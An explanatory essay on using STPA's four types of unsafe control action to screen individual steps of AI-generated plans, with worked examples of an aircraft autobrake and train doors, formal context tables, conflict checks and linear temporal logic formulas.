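# Screening the steps of AI-generated plans with the four STPA categories of unsafe control action

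## The four categories and what it means to apply them to a plan

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method of hazard analysis, which means finding out how a system could do harm before it does any. Its main guide is the *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018). Leveson (2026) reports in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* that engineers in aviation, defence and the car industry use the method widely. Most older methods start from parts that fail. STPA also covers accidents in which no part fails but one gives a command that is wrong for the situation.

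The loss of the Mars Polar Lander was an accident of this kind. Its software had to shut down the descent engines at landing, using a signal from sensors on the legs. As Leveson and Thomas describe it, the legs set off the same signal when they unfolded during the descent. The software treated this as a landing and cut the engines about 40 metres above the surface. The sensors and software had worked as designed, but the shutdown command, which would have been safe after landing, was fatal because it came during the descent.

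In STPA, a *loss* means losing something that the system's stakeholders are unwilling to give up, such as lives, property, a mission or confidential information. A *hazard* is a system state that leads to a loss under worst-case conditions, and it must be something the system's designers or operators can control. At a nuclear plant, the escape of radioactive material is a hazard because engineers can control it, but the wind is not. A *controller* is a person, program or AI system that can issue commands, called *control actions*, to the process it controls. *Feedback* is information the controller receives from that process and uses to build its *process model*, which is its representation of the state of the process. The lander's process model, for example, represented the craft as already standing on Mars.

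STPA has four stages. Analysts first define the purpose of the analysis by listing the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that lead to them. Second, they draw the control structure, a diagram of which controllers command which processes and what feedback each controller gets. Third, they work out when each control action would be unsafe. Finally, they write loss scenarios, which explain why a controller might issue an unsafe command or why a correct command might not take effect.

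### Four ways for a command to be unsafe

The four categories belong to the third stage. An *unsafe control action* is a control action, given or withheld, that leads to a hazard in a particular context and a worst-case environment. *Context* here means the actual state of the system and its surroundings at the time. Leveson and Thomas list four ways in which this can happen:

1. "Not providing the control action leads to a hazard." The controller stays silent when the process needs the command.
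2. "Providing the control action leads to a hazard." The command is wrong for the situation, or wrong in its amount or direction.
3. "Providing a potentially safe control action" at the wrong moment: "too early, too late, or in the wrong order". The same command at another moment could have been harmless.
4. "The control action lasts too long or is stopped too soon", a category for continuous commands only.

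They call the list provably complete, so that any further kind is a subdivision of one of these four.

A properly written unsafe control action has five parts. The Handbook's model example concerns an aircraft's autobrake, which, once the pilots have armed it, automatically slows the aircraft after a landing or a rejected takeoff. The autobrake is a function of the brake system control unit (BSCU), the computer that works the wheel brakes. The example reads "BSCU Autobrake provides Brake command during a normal takeoff [H-4.3]". "BSCU Autobrake" is the source, "provides" is the type (one of the four), "Brake command" is the control action, "during a normal takeoff" is the context, and the bracket is the link to a numbered hazard. H-4.3 is deceleration after V1, the point in the takeoff run beyond which stopping is more dangerous than going on. The pattern also fits other machines, as in an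 example from Thomas's *STPA Scenarios New Approach*, where a car's computer shifts into Park while the vehicle is moving.

Of the five parts, the context takes the most care. Nobody can tell whether "brake" is a dangerous command without knowing what the aircraft is doing. Leveson and Thomas warn against writing down the outcome or the controller's belief instead. "Provides Brake command resulting in a collision" states the outcome and leaves out the circumstances that anyone would need to know to prevent it. If the autobrake brakes during takeoff, the context is the takeoff. The controller's belief that the aircraft is landing may explain the braking, but that explanation belongs in the fourth stage.

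### The autobrake in all four columns

The Handbook lists its results in a table with one column for each category. The column for withheld commands describes an aircraft that has landed with the autobrake armed and doesn't slow down enough on the runway because no brake command comes. A longer version of the table in an appendix adds two more contexts. If no brake command comes during a rejected takeoff, the aircraft may run out of runway. After a normal takeoff, the brakes have to stop the wheels from spinning before the landing gear retracts, so a missing command can cause damage.

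The column for commands that are unsafe to give has the case of the normal takeoff. It also has cases in which braking is right and the braking command is still wrong, because Leveson and Thomas divide this category into three:

- contexts in which the command may never be safe, such as braking during a normal takeoff;
- contexts in which too little or too much of it is unsafe, such as weak braking after touchdown, or braking so hard that it does harm of its own;
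- contexts in which its direction is unsafe, such as harder braking on one side, which swings the aircraft off its line.

The second and third subdivisions apply only to commands that carry a parameter, so they don't apply to a plain on/off command. The autobrake's command specifies how much to brake, and that amount can be wrong. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) adds repetition to the ways in which giving a command can be unsafe. This matters to a reviewer wherever software retries a request that seems to have gone unanswered, because the retry can send a correct payment a second time.

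Under timing, the brake command can come too long after touchdown, or before it, so that the aircraft lands with its brakes on and bursts a tyre. A command can also come in the wrong order. The autobrake should stop the wheels after lift-off and before the gear folds. If it gives that command while the wheels are still on the ground, it brakes the aircraft during takeoff.

The last category is duration. The autobrake can release the brakes before the aircraft has slowed to a safe taxiing speed, or hold them so long that the aircraft stops on the runway.

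Braking after touchdown appears in every column of the table. It can be withheld, too weak, too late or released too early, and a reviewer who has agreed that the aircraft should brake has ruled out only the first of these faults. Leveson and Thomas write "TBD", to be determined, wherever an entry needs a number. For example, how many seconds after touchdown count as too late depends on the aircraft and the runway. An analyst can use the four questions to find which numbers are missing, but someone who knows aircraft has to supply them.

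### Continuous and discrete commands

The fourth category applies only to commands that last over time. If the brakes grip for as long as the autobrake keeps sending its brake command, the command has a beginning and an end, and either can go wrong without the other. The autobrake may start on time but stop a moment later. The third category would miss this fault because the command started on time.

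Suppose the designers had instead given the autobrake two separate commands, Start Braking and Stop Braking. Both are discrete commands, with no duration, so the fourth column is empty for each. The fault "stops braking too soon" becomes "gives the Stop Braking command too early", which is an error of timing. Leveson and Thomas go through this conversion to show that the analysis covers the same faults either way. They treat the pilots' command to power off the brake computer the same way. It is also discrete, so its fourth column reads "N/A", and the danger that the computer stays off too long appears under a different command, as Power On not given or given too late.

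A reviewer can safely mark the duration category "not applicable" for a discrete command only if they also review the command that ends its effect. If a plan has a step that switches off an alarm but no step that switches it back on, the alarm stays off too long, and a reviewer who checks only the listed steps will not find this fault in any row of the table. The Handbook advises analysts to double-check every category they have marked as not applicable.

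### From a command to a plan step

A plan is a list of intended control actions. Each *plan step* is one control action and its intended place in the sequence. The step's context, meaning the conditions under which it will run, does not exist yet, so someone has to predict it.

One of the Handbook's appendix tables reads almost like a plan already. It concerns astronauts on the International Space Station who receive the H-II Transfer Vehicle, an uncrewed cargo craft. When the craft has come to a stop in a fixed zone near the station, the crew sends the command Free Drift, and then carries out Capture. Free Drift is unsafe if the craft is still approaching. Capture is unsafe if the craft is not in free drift. The context of the second step is therefore the result of the first, and if the Free Drift command gets lost on the way, the second step is still word for word the step that a reviewer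 approved, and has become dangerous. (Capture also takes time, so it has a fourth column: the crew can keep at it too long after an emergency has begun.)

Reviewing a plan therefore differs from analyzing a design. The analyst identifies every context in which a command would be unsafe and writes a rule for each, such as "the autobrake must not brake during a normal takeoff." Because the rules apply to every flight, the analyst does not need to predict the conditions of any particular one. The reviewer is judging a step on a single occasion, so they need to know which contexts are dangerous and predict whether any of them will hold when the step is carried out.

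STPA's worst-case attitude is hard to apply when reviewing a plan. Leveson and Thomas list an unsafe control action even when the pilots would probably notice it in time or a backup system exists, since the pilots may miss it and the backup may fail. This adds little work for a designer, because the result is one more requirement. But a reviewer who held every step to the same standard would have to object to nearly all of them, because almost any consequential command is unsafe in some context. The reviewer therefore has to decide how far the real context might plausibly differ from the expected one, which the four categories don't determine.

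Thomas turns the categories into rules for human operators about when to give a command, when not to give it, and within how many seconds of a particular event to give it or stop it. A reviewer can attach a similar condition to a doubtful step without needing a good forecast. For example, "capture the craft" becomes "capture the craft once it reports free drift", and whoever is there at the time judges whether the condition is met.

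### Planner, executor, reviewer

The *planner* writes the plan, the *reviewer* judges it beforehand, and the *executor* carries it out. A single AI system can fill more than one of these roles, but at different times and with different information. The planner has the information available when it writes the steps, and the reviewer often has little beyond the plan itself. Only the executor receives feedback while the steps are running, though it may not use it.

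These beliefs don't belong in the context field, which records when a step is dangerous. "The assistant emails the report while an outsider is on the distribution list" gives a context, but "The assistant emails the report because it assumes everyone on the list is a colleague" gives a reason, which helps with the repair.

In STPA's terms, the executor is the source of the command, and the planner is also a controller, one level above it. Leveson and Thomas count an airline's standard operating procedures as a form of control over its crews, and a plan controls its executor in much the same way. They add that control does not imply obedience. An executor can skip a step, repeat it or reach it late, so approving a plan covers only what the executor is supposed to do.

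### A blank screening form

Every objection to a step has to point to a hazard, so analysts list the hazards first, and the four questions can find only problems that lead to a hazard on that list. Thomas (2020), in *Introduction to STPA*, gives the example of a pump with which hospital patients dose themselves with painkillers. An opioid overdose is one hazard. An underdose is another, because the analysts counted unrelieved pain among the losses. If they had counted only injury from the drug, the first question, which asks whether withholding an action is unsafe, would have found nothing wrong with withholding a dose. Similarly, if a hazard list for an AI assistant contains only things the assistant might do to people, the first question can't identify harm from its failure to act.

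Leveson and Thomas advise keeping the list of hazards short, usually to no more than seven to ten. Each hazard should describe a state of the whole system, not a faulty part or a cause. It should also avoid the word "unsafe", which would make the definition circular. A reviewer can then fill in one copy of the lower part of this form for each step.

Hazards, each with the loss it leads to:

H-1: ____________________ [loss: __________]

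H-2: ____________________ [loss: __________]

H-3: ____________________ [loss: __________]

| Plan step no. ___ | Reviewer's entry | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Command, and who or what carries it out | | – |
| Context expected when the step runs, and the grounds for expecting it | | – |
| In what context is it hazardous to withhold the command? | | |
| In what context is it hazardous to give it (at all; too much or too little; in the wrong direction)? | | |
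| When would it come too early, too late or out of order? | | |
| If it is continuous: when would it stop too soon or go on too long? | | |
| Verdict: accept, change, attach a condition, or refuse | | – |

The row for withholding a command covers only the steps in the plan. A step the planner omitted has no form to fill in, which matters a good deal for household robots.

### An adaptation of the method

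Leveson and her colleagues built STPA to analyse system designs, so applying its third stage to the individual steps of a plan is an adaptation. Leveson recommends starting at the very beginning of development, when engineers can still design a hazard away, and notes that fewer options remain once a detailed design exists. A reviewer of plans starts later, when the executor, its tools and its permissions are already in place and only the plan can still be changed. Work applying STPA to AI has mostly analysed whole systems too. For example, *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) applies the four stages to whole systems in sequence, either early in development or after deployment.

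The evidence for the method also comes from complete analyses. Leveson reports a comparison at a fertiliser plant, where one expert team used STPA and another used HAZOP, an older technique that searches for deviations from intended operation. Neither team knew that the plant had since had a hydrogen fire. The HAZOP team recommended 436 actions but missed a problem with a gas supply valve that had contributed to the fire. The STPA team, which was less than half the size and took less than half the time, anticipated the causes. The comparison covers only one plant, and Leveson is the method's leading advocate. Even if her report is accurate, it lends limited support to step-by-step screening. The HAZOP team also overlooked conflicting commands from several controllers, missing feedback, and operators' false assumptions about the automation. Analysts find such faults largely by drawing the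 control structure and writing loss scenarios, and a reviewer who has only a list of steps does neither.

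## Train doors: judging one command in every context

The analyst has to think up the contexts in which to ask the four questions. Whoever filled in the autobrake table had to remember rejected takeoffs and spinning wheels, and the table would not have shown if one was missing. Thomas (2013), in his MIT dissertation *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis*, calls this approach ad hoc. He instead proposes listing the conditions that matter, forming every combination of them, and judging the command in each one.

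His running example is the controller that opens and closes the doors of a train. It could be a program or a member of staff, and the analysis is the same for both. The losses are injuries to people who fall out of the train, get hit by a closing door or can't escape in an emergency. Three hazards lead to them:

- H-1: the doors close on someone who is standing in the doorway.
- H-2: the doors open while the train is moving or outside a station.
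- H-3: people can't leave the train in an emergency.

"Emergency" here means only a condition that requires people to evacuate the train, such as fire, smoke or toxic gas.

Thomas begins with the usual table of four columns. In shortened form, its hazardous entries are these:

| Command | Withheld | Given | Wrong time or order | Stopped too soon or applied too long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open doors | During an evacuation (H-3); after the doors have closed on someone (H-1) | While the train is moving, or away from a platform (H-2) | Before the train has stopped (H-2); late in an emergency (H-3) | Doors stop opening too soon in an emergency (H-3) |
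| Close doors | Before the train moves off (H-2) | With someone in the doorway (H-1); during an evacuation (H-3) | Before passengers have finished boarding (H-1); after the train has started (H-2) | Doors stop before they have fully closed (H-2) |

The columns overlap because, as Thomas notes, opening the doors "before the train has stopped" is the same fault as opening them "while the train is moving". He also marked doors that stay shut at an ordinary stop as not hazardous. Passengers would be annoyed, but annoyance is not one of the listed losses, so none of the three hazards covers this case.

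Words like "too early" are a weakness of such tables because an engineer can't build anything from them. Thomas suggests replacing them with the condition that makes the timing wrong. For example, "the robotic arm captures the spacecraft too early" becomes "the robotic arm captures the spacecraft while its thrusters are on". After writing down a condition such as "the train is moving", an analyst can also ask what other values it could have (stopped) and what other conditions might matter (where the train is).

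### The formal definition

An earlier version of the work, a report for Sandia National Laboratories with the same title (Thomas, 2012), defines an unsafe control action as a group of four elements, (S, T, CA, C). These are the source, type, control action and context in the Handbook's pattern, and T is either Provided or Not Provided.

Opening the doors of a moving train is then written as (train door controller, Provided, open doors, train is moving). The dissertation uses the same structure but writes SC for S and Co for C.

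A *variable* is something about the system or its surroundings that can take two or more values, such as the train's motion. A *condition* pairs a variable with one value, for example (train motion, stopped). A context combines several conditions, each about a different variable, so the train can't be both moving and stopped. The hazards give four variables: the doorway (H-1), the train's motion and position (H-2), and an emergency (H-3).

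The Handbook's fifth part, the link to a hazard, is a requirement here. In 2012 Thomas required that the four elements together "must cause" a hazard. By 2013 the wording was "must be able to cause". This fits STPA's worst-case approach better, because a passenger near an open door doesn't always fall.

T has only two values, so Thomas handles the Handbook's other two categories, timing and duration, separately. For timing, he adds columns in which the analyst notes whether a command would be hazardous in a given context if it came too early or too late. He eliminates duration by the same conversion as with the autobrake, since his controller has separate commands to open doors, stop opening doors, close doors and stop closing doors. Thomas admits that he could fold timing into the two basic types as well, but he keeps the columns because analysts tend to find more hazards when they see "too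 early" and "too late" written out.

### Eight contexts in five rows

For the command to open the doors, Thomas uses three conditions with two values each, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 contexts. His table needs five rows for them:

| Train motion | Emergency | Position | Hazardous to open? | Hazardous if too early? | Hazardous if too late? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving | No | Doesn't matter | Yes | Yes | Yes |
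| Moving | Yes | Doesn't matter | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Stopped | Yes | Doesn't matter | No | No | Yes |
| Stopped | No | Not at a platform | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Stopped | No | At a platform | No | No | No |

Each "doesn't matter" merges two contexts into one row. For example, if the train has stopped and is on fire, the doors should open wherever it stands, and the only remaining danger is a delay in opening them.

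Withholding the command needs a table of its own, because the answers are not simply the reverse. Here Thomas adds the fourth condition, whether someone is in the doorway, and so has 16 contexts. His dissertation covers them in six rows. The last column below counts the contexts in each:

| Train motion | Emergency | Position | Doorway | Hazardous not to open? | Contexts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
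| Stopped | No | At a platform | Clear | No | 1 |
| Stopped | No | Not at a platform | Clear | No | 1 |
| Stopped | No | At a platform | Person in it | Yes | 1 |
| Stopped | No | Not at a platform | Person in it | No | 1 |
| Stopped | Yes | Doesn't matter | Doesn't matter | Yes | 4 |
| Moving | Doesn't matter | Doesn't matter | Doesn't matter | No | 8 |

Some of these entries record a decision. If the doors have trapped someone while the train is stopped in a tunnel, opening them could let the person fall onto the track, but leaving them shut keeps the person trapped. Thomas explicitly assumes that the doors should stay shut while the controller alerts the crew.

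The first table also conflicts with a literal reading of H-2. Opening the doors of a burning train in a tunnel is opening them outside a station, but the table has "No" in that row. The entry is sensible because getting passengers out of a fire matters more than avoiding H-2, but a reader of the finished table can't see that whoever filled in the row had weighed one hazard against another.

### How fast the contexts multiply

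The number of contexts is the product of the number of values each condition can take. If every condition has two values, each added condition doubles the number of contexts, so *n* conditions give 2ⁿ. Three conditions give 8 contexts, and six give 64.

In a real controller, variables can have more than two values. Thomas's slides on the same example, *Generating Executable Software Requirements through Hazard Analysis*, add the value "unknown" to every variable, since a controller still has to do something when a sensor gives no reading. They also add the position of the door, which can be fully open, fully closed, partially open or unknown. Four variables with three values and one with four make 3⁴ × 4 = 324 contexts for a single command.

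The number of contexts rises again when the analysis uses sensor readings, which are what a controller receives, instead of broad conditions such as "an emergency". The dissertation has a detailed table with ten sensors: a light curtain across the doorway, a force sensor in the door, three speed sensors, two platform sensors, and detectors for fire, smoke and toxic gas. With two possible values each, they produce 1,024 contexts. If all four door commands depended on all ten readings, someone would have to make 8,192 judgements to cover both giving and withholding each command in every context.

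Nobody does this by hand, and Thomas doesn't expect anyone to. His main remedy is to work at a high level first. One column for "emergency" replaces separate columns for fire, smoke and gas, and a train's speed is listed only as moving or stopped. Software can then derive the detailed table from the short one if engineers specify how readings map to conditions, such as which speeds count as "moving". The values still have to cover every possibility, and a list of only "open" and "closed" misses a door that is half open.

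Engineers can also use a few rules to fill in a large table. Thomas's second example is the main steam isolation valve in a nuclear power plant, which seals off a steam generator when a pipe leaks or a tube bursts. Closing the valve also removes one way for the reactor to lose heat. Four two-valued conditions give 16 contexts, and the rule "closing the valve while other cooling is inadequate risks overheating" covers eight of them. A program can apply such rules and report the rows where two rules conflict or no rule applies. Thomas reports that analysts have completed tables with hundreds of rows this way.

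For early design work, Thomas has a program list every combination of controller, type, command and context, and engineers then cross out the harmless ones. With the three conditions from the first table and all four door commands, the list has 64 candidates (8 contexts × 4 commands × 2 types). Thomas calls the engineers' part "essentially a trimming exercise" because the list already includes every hazardous combination of these items.

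Asare, Lach and Stankovic (2013) propose *FSTPA-I*, a rival formal version of this stage that is meant to automate the trimming as well. They object to listing the candidates and leaving the engineer to decide what is hazardous, because engineers may disagree. In their version, the engineer specifies the system's states, commands and safety constraints, and an algorithm looks for violations. They also define timing numerically. In one example, a machine has a dangerous power source behind a door, and the power must be off whenever the door is open. A computer needs a moment to detect the door's state, so each command gets a window with an earliest and a latest time, and a command is "too late" if it comes after the window ends.

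Thomas answers in the dissertation that no full model of the system exists early in a project, and that models of anything other than software only approximate physical reality. Asare and colleagues concede that choosing the safety constraints is still largely manual work. Their method therefore moves human judgement from the last column of the table to the constraints, where people make it fewer times and state it more precisely. This is a real gain when someone has modelled the machine, but a reviewer who gets a plan for tidying a kitchen or rearranging a calendar will rarely have such a model and has to do the trimming by hand.

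### When opening and not opening are both dangerous

The completed tables say when a command is hazardous. Thomas uses them to work out what the controller must do, with three functions that are each either true or false:

- HP(H, S, CA, C) is true if hazard H results when controller S gives command CA in context C.
- HNP(H, S, CA, C) is true if hazard H results when S does not give CA in C.
- R(S, CA, C) is true if S is required to give CA in C.

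Two rules connect them, for every hazard, controller, command and context:

1. HP(H, S, CA, C) ⇒ ¬R(S, CA, C). If giving the command is hazardous, the controller must not be required to give it.
2. HNP(H, S, CA, C) ⇒ R(S, CA, C). If withholding it is hazardous, the controller must give it.

When the train is moving and there is no emergency, HP is true for opening the doors, so R is false and the doors stay shut. When the train has stopped and is on fire, HNP is true, so R is true and the doors open. At an ordinary platform stop with a clear doorway, neither HP nor HNP is true, so the rules allow R to be either true or false. A controller that kept the doors shut at every station unless there was a fire would satisfy both rules. To exclude it, Thomas adds a function FP for commands the train needs to do its job, and requires those commands too. Similarly, a reviewer who screens a plan only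 for hazards could approve one that achieves nothing.

The two rules can't both hold if giving and withholding the command are each hazardous in the same context. Thomas's conflict check looks for this:

3. HP(H₁, S, CA, C) ⇒ ¬HNP(H₂, S, CA, C).

H₁ and H₂ may be different hazards or the same one. If the check fails, no version of R is safe, and the engineers have to change the design. The standard example is a fire on a moving train. Passengers may fall out if the doors open, but they can't escape if the doors stay shut. Thomas's solution is to let passengers move to another carriage, brake the train, and open the doors once it has stopped.

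The check compares only what people have written in the tables. In the slides, Thomas marks both opening and not opening the doors as hazardous when there is a fire on a moving train, and the check reports a conflict. In the dissertation, he discusses the same conflict, but the check would miss it because the second table has "No" for every moving train, whether or not there is a fire.

The method can also find a conflict that its author passed over. One table in the slides marks opening the doors as hazardous whenever the train has stopped away from a platform and there is no emergency. Another marks *not* opening them as hazardous whenever the train has stopped and the doors are closing on something. Both apply to a train that has stopped in a tunnel with its doors closing on a passenger. The slides don't list this as a conflict, and the specification that Thomas derives from the tables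 requires the doors to open, which breaks rule 1. The dissertation keeps the doors shut in the same situation. The overlap is hard to see because the tables use "doesn't matter" entries, so neither has a row for this specific case. A program that writes out every context would find it immediately.

At the nuclear plant, the check flags seven of the 16 contexts, all with a leak or rupture and inadequate cooling from other systems. In these contexts, closing the valve cuts off the only cooling that still works, and leaving it open may release contaminated steam. Thomas suggests that leaving the valve open may be best until the operators find a solution, and wants experts to review that assumption.

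If a plan step falls in such a context, the reviewer can't fix it by approving or deleting it. An earlier step has to change the context, as braking does for the train.

### Are the four categories "provably complete"?

Leveson and Thomas state this in the Handbook without a proof, and they deliberately leave out references because they wrote it for practitioners. Thomas's dissertation formalizes this stage of STPA mathematically, but its chapters on the procedure and the formal version don't contain a proof either. The closest result is the one behind the trimming exercise, that the program's list includes every hazardous combination of the controllers, commands and conditions that someone has entered.

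The four categories cover every hazardous case because the second includes whatever the others leave out. In any context, a controller either gives a command or doesn't. If it doesn't and a hazard follows, the fault belongs to the first category. If it does and a hazard follows, the command is wrong in its timing, in its duration if it is continuous, or in some other way. The third and fourth categories cover timing and duration, and the second covers everything else, including a wrong amount or direction.

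So the claim is true, but it also holds for any list that starts from "given or not given" and then divides up the commands that were given. Other papers divide them differently. *From STPA to Safe Behavior Models* (2024) has six types: provided, not provided, too late, too early, applied too long and stopped too soon. *Toward Faithful and Complete Answer Construction from a Single Document* (2026) has four, including a separate type for magnitude but none for duration.

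The finer divisions remind analysts what to look for. For example, early applications of STPA did not include "applied too long". By Thomas's account, it was added in 2011, after his procedure had identified hazardous commands that analysts had not found before. Analysts had missed these commands even though the commands logically belonged under "given".

Completeness also depends on three lists that people write: the hazards, the commands and the conditions. Without hazard H-3, not opening the doors of a burning train would count as harmless. If the analyst forgets that the controller can stop the doors halfway, nobody asks any of the four questions about that command. A missing condition is harder to notice. If the table for withholding had no column for the doorway, the row "stopped, no emergency, at a platform" would cover both a harmless situation and one with a passenger caught in the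 door, and either answer would be wrong for one of them.

Thomas says that his approach is not infallible and depends on the user to find the relevant variables. An omission can also spread to later work. *A Systematic and Semi-Automatic Safety-Based Test Case Generation Approach* (2016) builds on his context tables to generate software tests, and the tests would most likely miss any condition missing from the tables.

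Some hazards occur without an unsafe command. If the controller orders the doors open during a fire and the motor jams, the passengers can't get out even though the command was right. The older wording of the first category covered this case by including commands that are "not followed", but the Handbook places it among the loss scenarios of the fourth stage. The formal definition also covers only one command at a time, so a hazard that arises from a combination of individually harmless commands has no row of its own.

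### One context instead of all of them

The first table reduces to a single rule that holds for every journey: the doors may open only if the train has stopped, and either it is at a platform or there is an emergency.

Suppose instead that an AI system has written a plan for a single journey, with the steps "stop at the next station" and "open the doors". A reviewer must decide whether the second step is safe. They expect the train to be stopped at the platform with no emergency, which is the situation in the last row of the first table. That row has "No" in all three columns, so they approve the step.

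Then the train overshoots and stops just beyond the platform. The reviewer read the table correctly, but the step now belongs in the row above, where opening the doors is hazardous at any time. (Whether the first step really led to the condition that the second one needs is a question about the order of events, which a program can check with temporal logic, a notation for statements about time.)

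A reviewer can allow for this by changing one condition at a time. If the train is still moving or is not at the platform, the step becomes hazardous. In an emergency, the step is still right, but delaying or skipping it becomes dangerous. For *n* two-valued conditions, the reviewer checks the expected context and the *n* contexts that differ from it in one condition. With the ten sensor readings, that is 11 contexts instead of 1,024, which a person could check.

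The shortcut misses hazards that arise only when two predictions are wrong at once. For example, a plan might call for evacuating a burning train at a platform. If the fire alarm is false, opening the doors there is harmless. If the fire is real but the train has stopped in a tunnel, opening them is right. But if the alarm is false and the train is in a tunnel, opening them exposes passengers to a fall onto the track for no reason. A reviewer who changes one prediction at a time passes both single changes and never checks the combination. The full table includes it in the row "stopped, no emergency, not at a platform".

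The reviewer could also attach the designer's rule to the step and leave the executor to apply it. That works only if the executor can observe the conditions in the rule. Thomas requires that a controller's process model contain every variable that appears in a hazardous context, and an executor with no signal showing whether the train is at a platform can't meet that requirement. For missing or corrupted signals, he suggests that the controller assume the train is not at a platform. This assumption does no harm in a fire, because the doors of a stopped train should then open anywhere. It can be dangerous at an ordinary stop, since a passenger caught in the doors would stay caught until the signal returned.

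## Train doors again: checking a whole sequence by machine

A context table covers one command at one moment, but a plan is a sequence, and the fault can lie between two steps, as when the train overshot the platform. Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a notation for rules about sequences. Amir Pnueli proposed it in 1977 for verifying computer programs. A program can check whether a given sequence obeys a rule written in LTL.

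### Five operators

LTL treats time as a row of separate moments, called a *trace*. At each moment, a simple statement such as "the train is moving" is either true or false. The usual signs combine such statements: ¬ for "not", ∧ for "and", ∨ for "or" and → for "if … then". An if-then statement counts as true whenever its first half is false, so "if the train is moving, the doors are shut" can't fail while the train stands still. Five operators add time:

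- G φ ("always"): φ is true now and at every later moment.
- F φ ("eventually"): φ is true now or at some later moment.
- X φ ("next"): φ is true at the next moment.
- φ U ψ ("until"): ψ comes true at some moment, and φ is true at every moment before that.
- φ R ψ ("release"): ψ stays true up to and including the moment when φ comes true. If φ never comes true, ψ stays true forever.

A trace obeys a formula if the formula is true at the first moment. Operators can be nested. For example, G(fire → F open) means that whenever there is a fire, the doors open then or later. F has no time limit, so doors that opened an hour into the fire would satisfy the formula.

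### Six rules for one command

*From STPA to Safe Behavior Models*, by Jette Petzold and Reinhard von Hanxleden, translates each of its six types of unsafe control action into a formula that rules it out. In the formulas, cv means the context holds and ca means the controller is giving the command.

| Type | Formula | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Provided | G(cv → ¬ca) | Never give the command in this context. |
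| Not provided | (cv → ((ca R cv) ∧ F ca)) ∧ G((¬cv ∧ X cv) → X((ca R cv) ∧ F ca)) | Each time the context begins, give the command at least once before it ends. |
| Too early | G((¬cv ∧ X cv) → ¬ca) | Don't give the command at the last moment before the context begins. |
| Too late | (cv → ca) ∧ G(¬cv → X(cv → ca)) | Give the command at the first moment of the context. |
| Applied too long | G((cv ∧ ca) → X(¬cv → ¬ca)) | If the context ends while you are giving the command, stop at once. |
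| Stopped too soon | G((cv ∧ ca) → X(¬ca → ¬cv)) | Once you are giving the command in this context, continue until the context ends. |

The expression ¬cv ∧ X cv is true only at the moment just before the context begins. Two of the formulas also have a part outside the G to cover a context that already holds at the first moment.

In the first rule, for "provided", the context cv is a situation in which the command is dangerous, such as a moving train. In the other five rules, cv is a situation in which the command should be given, such as a stopped train that people need to leave.

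### An evacuation in eight moments

This example is the author's own. Smoke breaks out on a train in a tunnel. The plan is to brake and then open the doors, which is Thomas's solution for a fire on a moving train. The controller holds the doors open with a continuous signal, and they close when the signal stops.

| Moment | Situation | Moving? | Stopped, with people needing to leave? | Open signal |
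|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Normal running | Yes | No | Off |
| 1 | Smoke alarm | Yes | No | Off |
| 2 | Braking | Yes | No | Off |
| 3 | Stopped in the tunnel, people leaving | No | Yes | On |
| 4 | The same | No | Yes | On |
| 5 | The same | No | Yes | On |
| 6 | Stopped in the tunnel, everyone out | No | No | Off |
| 7 | The driver takes the empty train away | Yes | No | Off |

LTL formulas normally apply to endless traces, so assume that the last row repeats forever. The context for the "provided" rule is the third column, and the context for the other five is the fourth. The plan passes all six rules, and for each rule a small change makes it fail:

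| Rule | Why the plan passes | Signal on in the failing variant | Why the variant fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provided | The signal is off at 0, 1, 2 and 7 | 3, 4, 5, 7 | The doors open at 7 while the train moves |
| Not provided | The context begins at 3, and the signal is on before it ends | Never | The context ends after 5 without a signal |
| Too early | The signal is off at 2 | 2, 3, 4, 5 | The signal is on one moment before the context begins |
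| Too late | The signal is on at 3 | 4, 5 | The signal is off at 3 |
| Applied too long | The context ends at 6, and so does the signal | 3, 4, 5, 6 | The signal is still on at 6 |
| Stopped too soon | The signal lasts as long as the context | 3, 4 | The signal is off at 5 with people still on board |

Four of the variants break only the rule in their own row. The one in which the doors open at moment 2 also breaks the "provided" rule, since the train is still moving, and the one in which they never open also breaks the "too late" rule.

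Like Thomas's two rules, these six would allow the doors to stay shut at every ordinary stop. Petzold and von Hanxleden therefore add *desired control actions*, which specify when a command serves the system's purpose. They reuse the "provided" and "not provided" formulas, so a program can check a plan's usefulness the same way it checks its safety.

### Two readings of "not provided"

"Not giving the command in this context is hazardous" can mean that the controller must give the command at every moment of the context, which is G(cv → ca), or at least once while the context lasts. Petzold and von Hanxleden choose the second reading because the first also rules out commands that come too late or stop too soon, and those types have their own rules.

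If the open signal is on only at moment 4, the plan breaks the "not provided" rule at moments 3 and 5 under the every-moment reading. Under the at-least-once reading, the plan passes that rule but breaks the "too late" and "stopped too soon" rules, one for each fault, so the planner gets more information about what to repair.

The choice matters more for discrete commands. If an assistant must alert an engineer during an outage, the every-moment reading requires a new message at every step until the outage ends. The at-least-once reading requires only one message but sets no limit on how many the assistant sends.

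The formula needs F ca to catch plans that stop halfway. Suppose the evacuation plan ended at moment 5 with the doors still shut. Because the last row repeats, the context would never end, and ca R cv would be true even though nobody could get out. Adding F ca makes the formula false in this case.

The paper's accompanying software doesn't follow the reading that the paper argues for. In the worked example, a car's adaptive cruise control, the software generates formulas for "not provided" that have the every-moment form. A reviewer who relies on such a tool should therefore read the formula as well as its label.

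### How the earlier rules differ

Asim Abdulkhaleq and Stefan Wagner had already published formulas for four of the types in *A Systematic and Semi-Automatic Safety-Based Test Case Generation Approach*. Their "provided" formula is the same, and they have none for "applied too long" or "stopped too soon". The other three differ:

- Not provided: G(cv → X ca)
- Too early: G((ca → cv) ∧ ¬(ca U cv))
- Too late: G((cv → ca) ∧ ¬(cv U ca))

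The X in the first formula gives the controller one moment to react, but it also requires the command one moment after the context has ended. (Petzold and von Hanxleden quote the formula without the X.) In the evacuation, the formula requires the signal at moments 4, 5 and 6. By moment 6 everyone is out and the train is still in the tunnel, and Thomas's table lists opening the doors in that situation as hazardous.

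Petzold and von Hanxleden object to the other two formulas with examples of harmless traces that fail them, but the problem is general. If a plan contains the command at some moment, the first half of the "too early" formula requires the context to hold at that moment. But then ca U cv is also true, because cv already holds, so the second half of the formula is false. Every plan that contains the command therefore fails. By the same argument, every plan in which the context ever arises fails the "too late" formula. A program that applied these two formulas to the evacuation would reject every version in which the train stops and people leave through the doors. Errors like this are at least easy to notice, because the program rejects plans that are obviously right.

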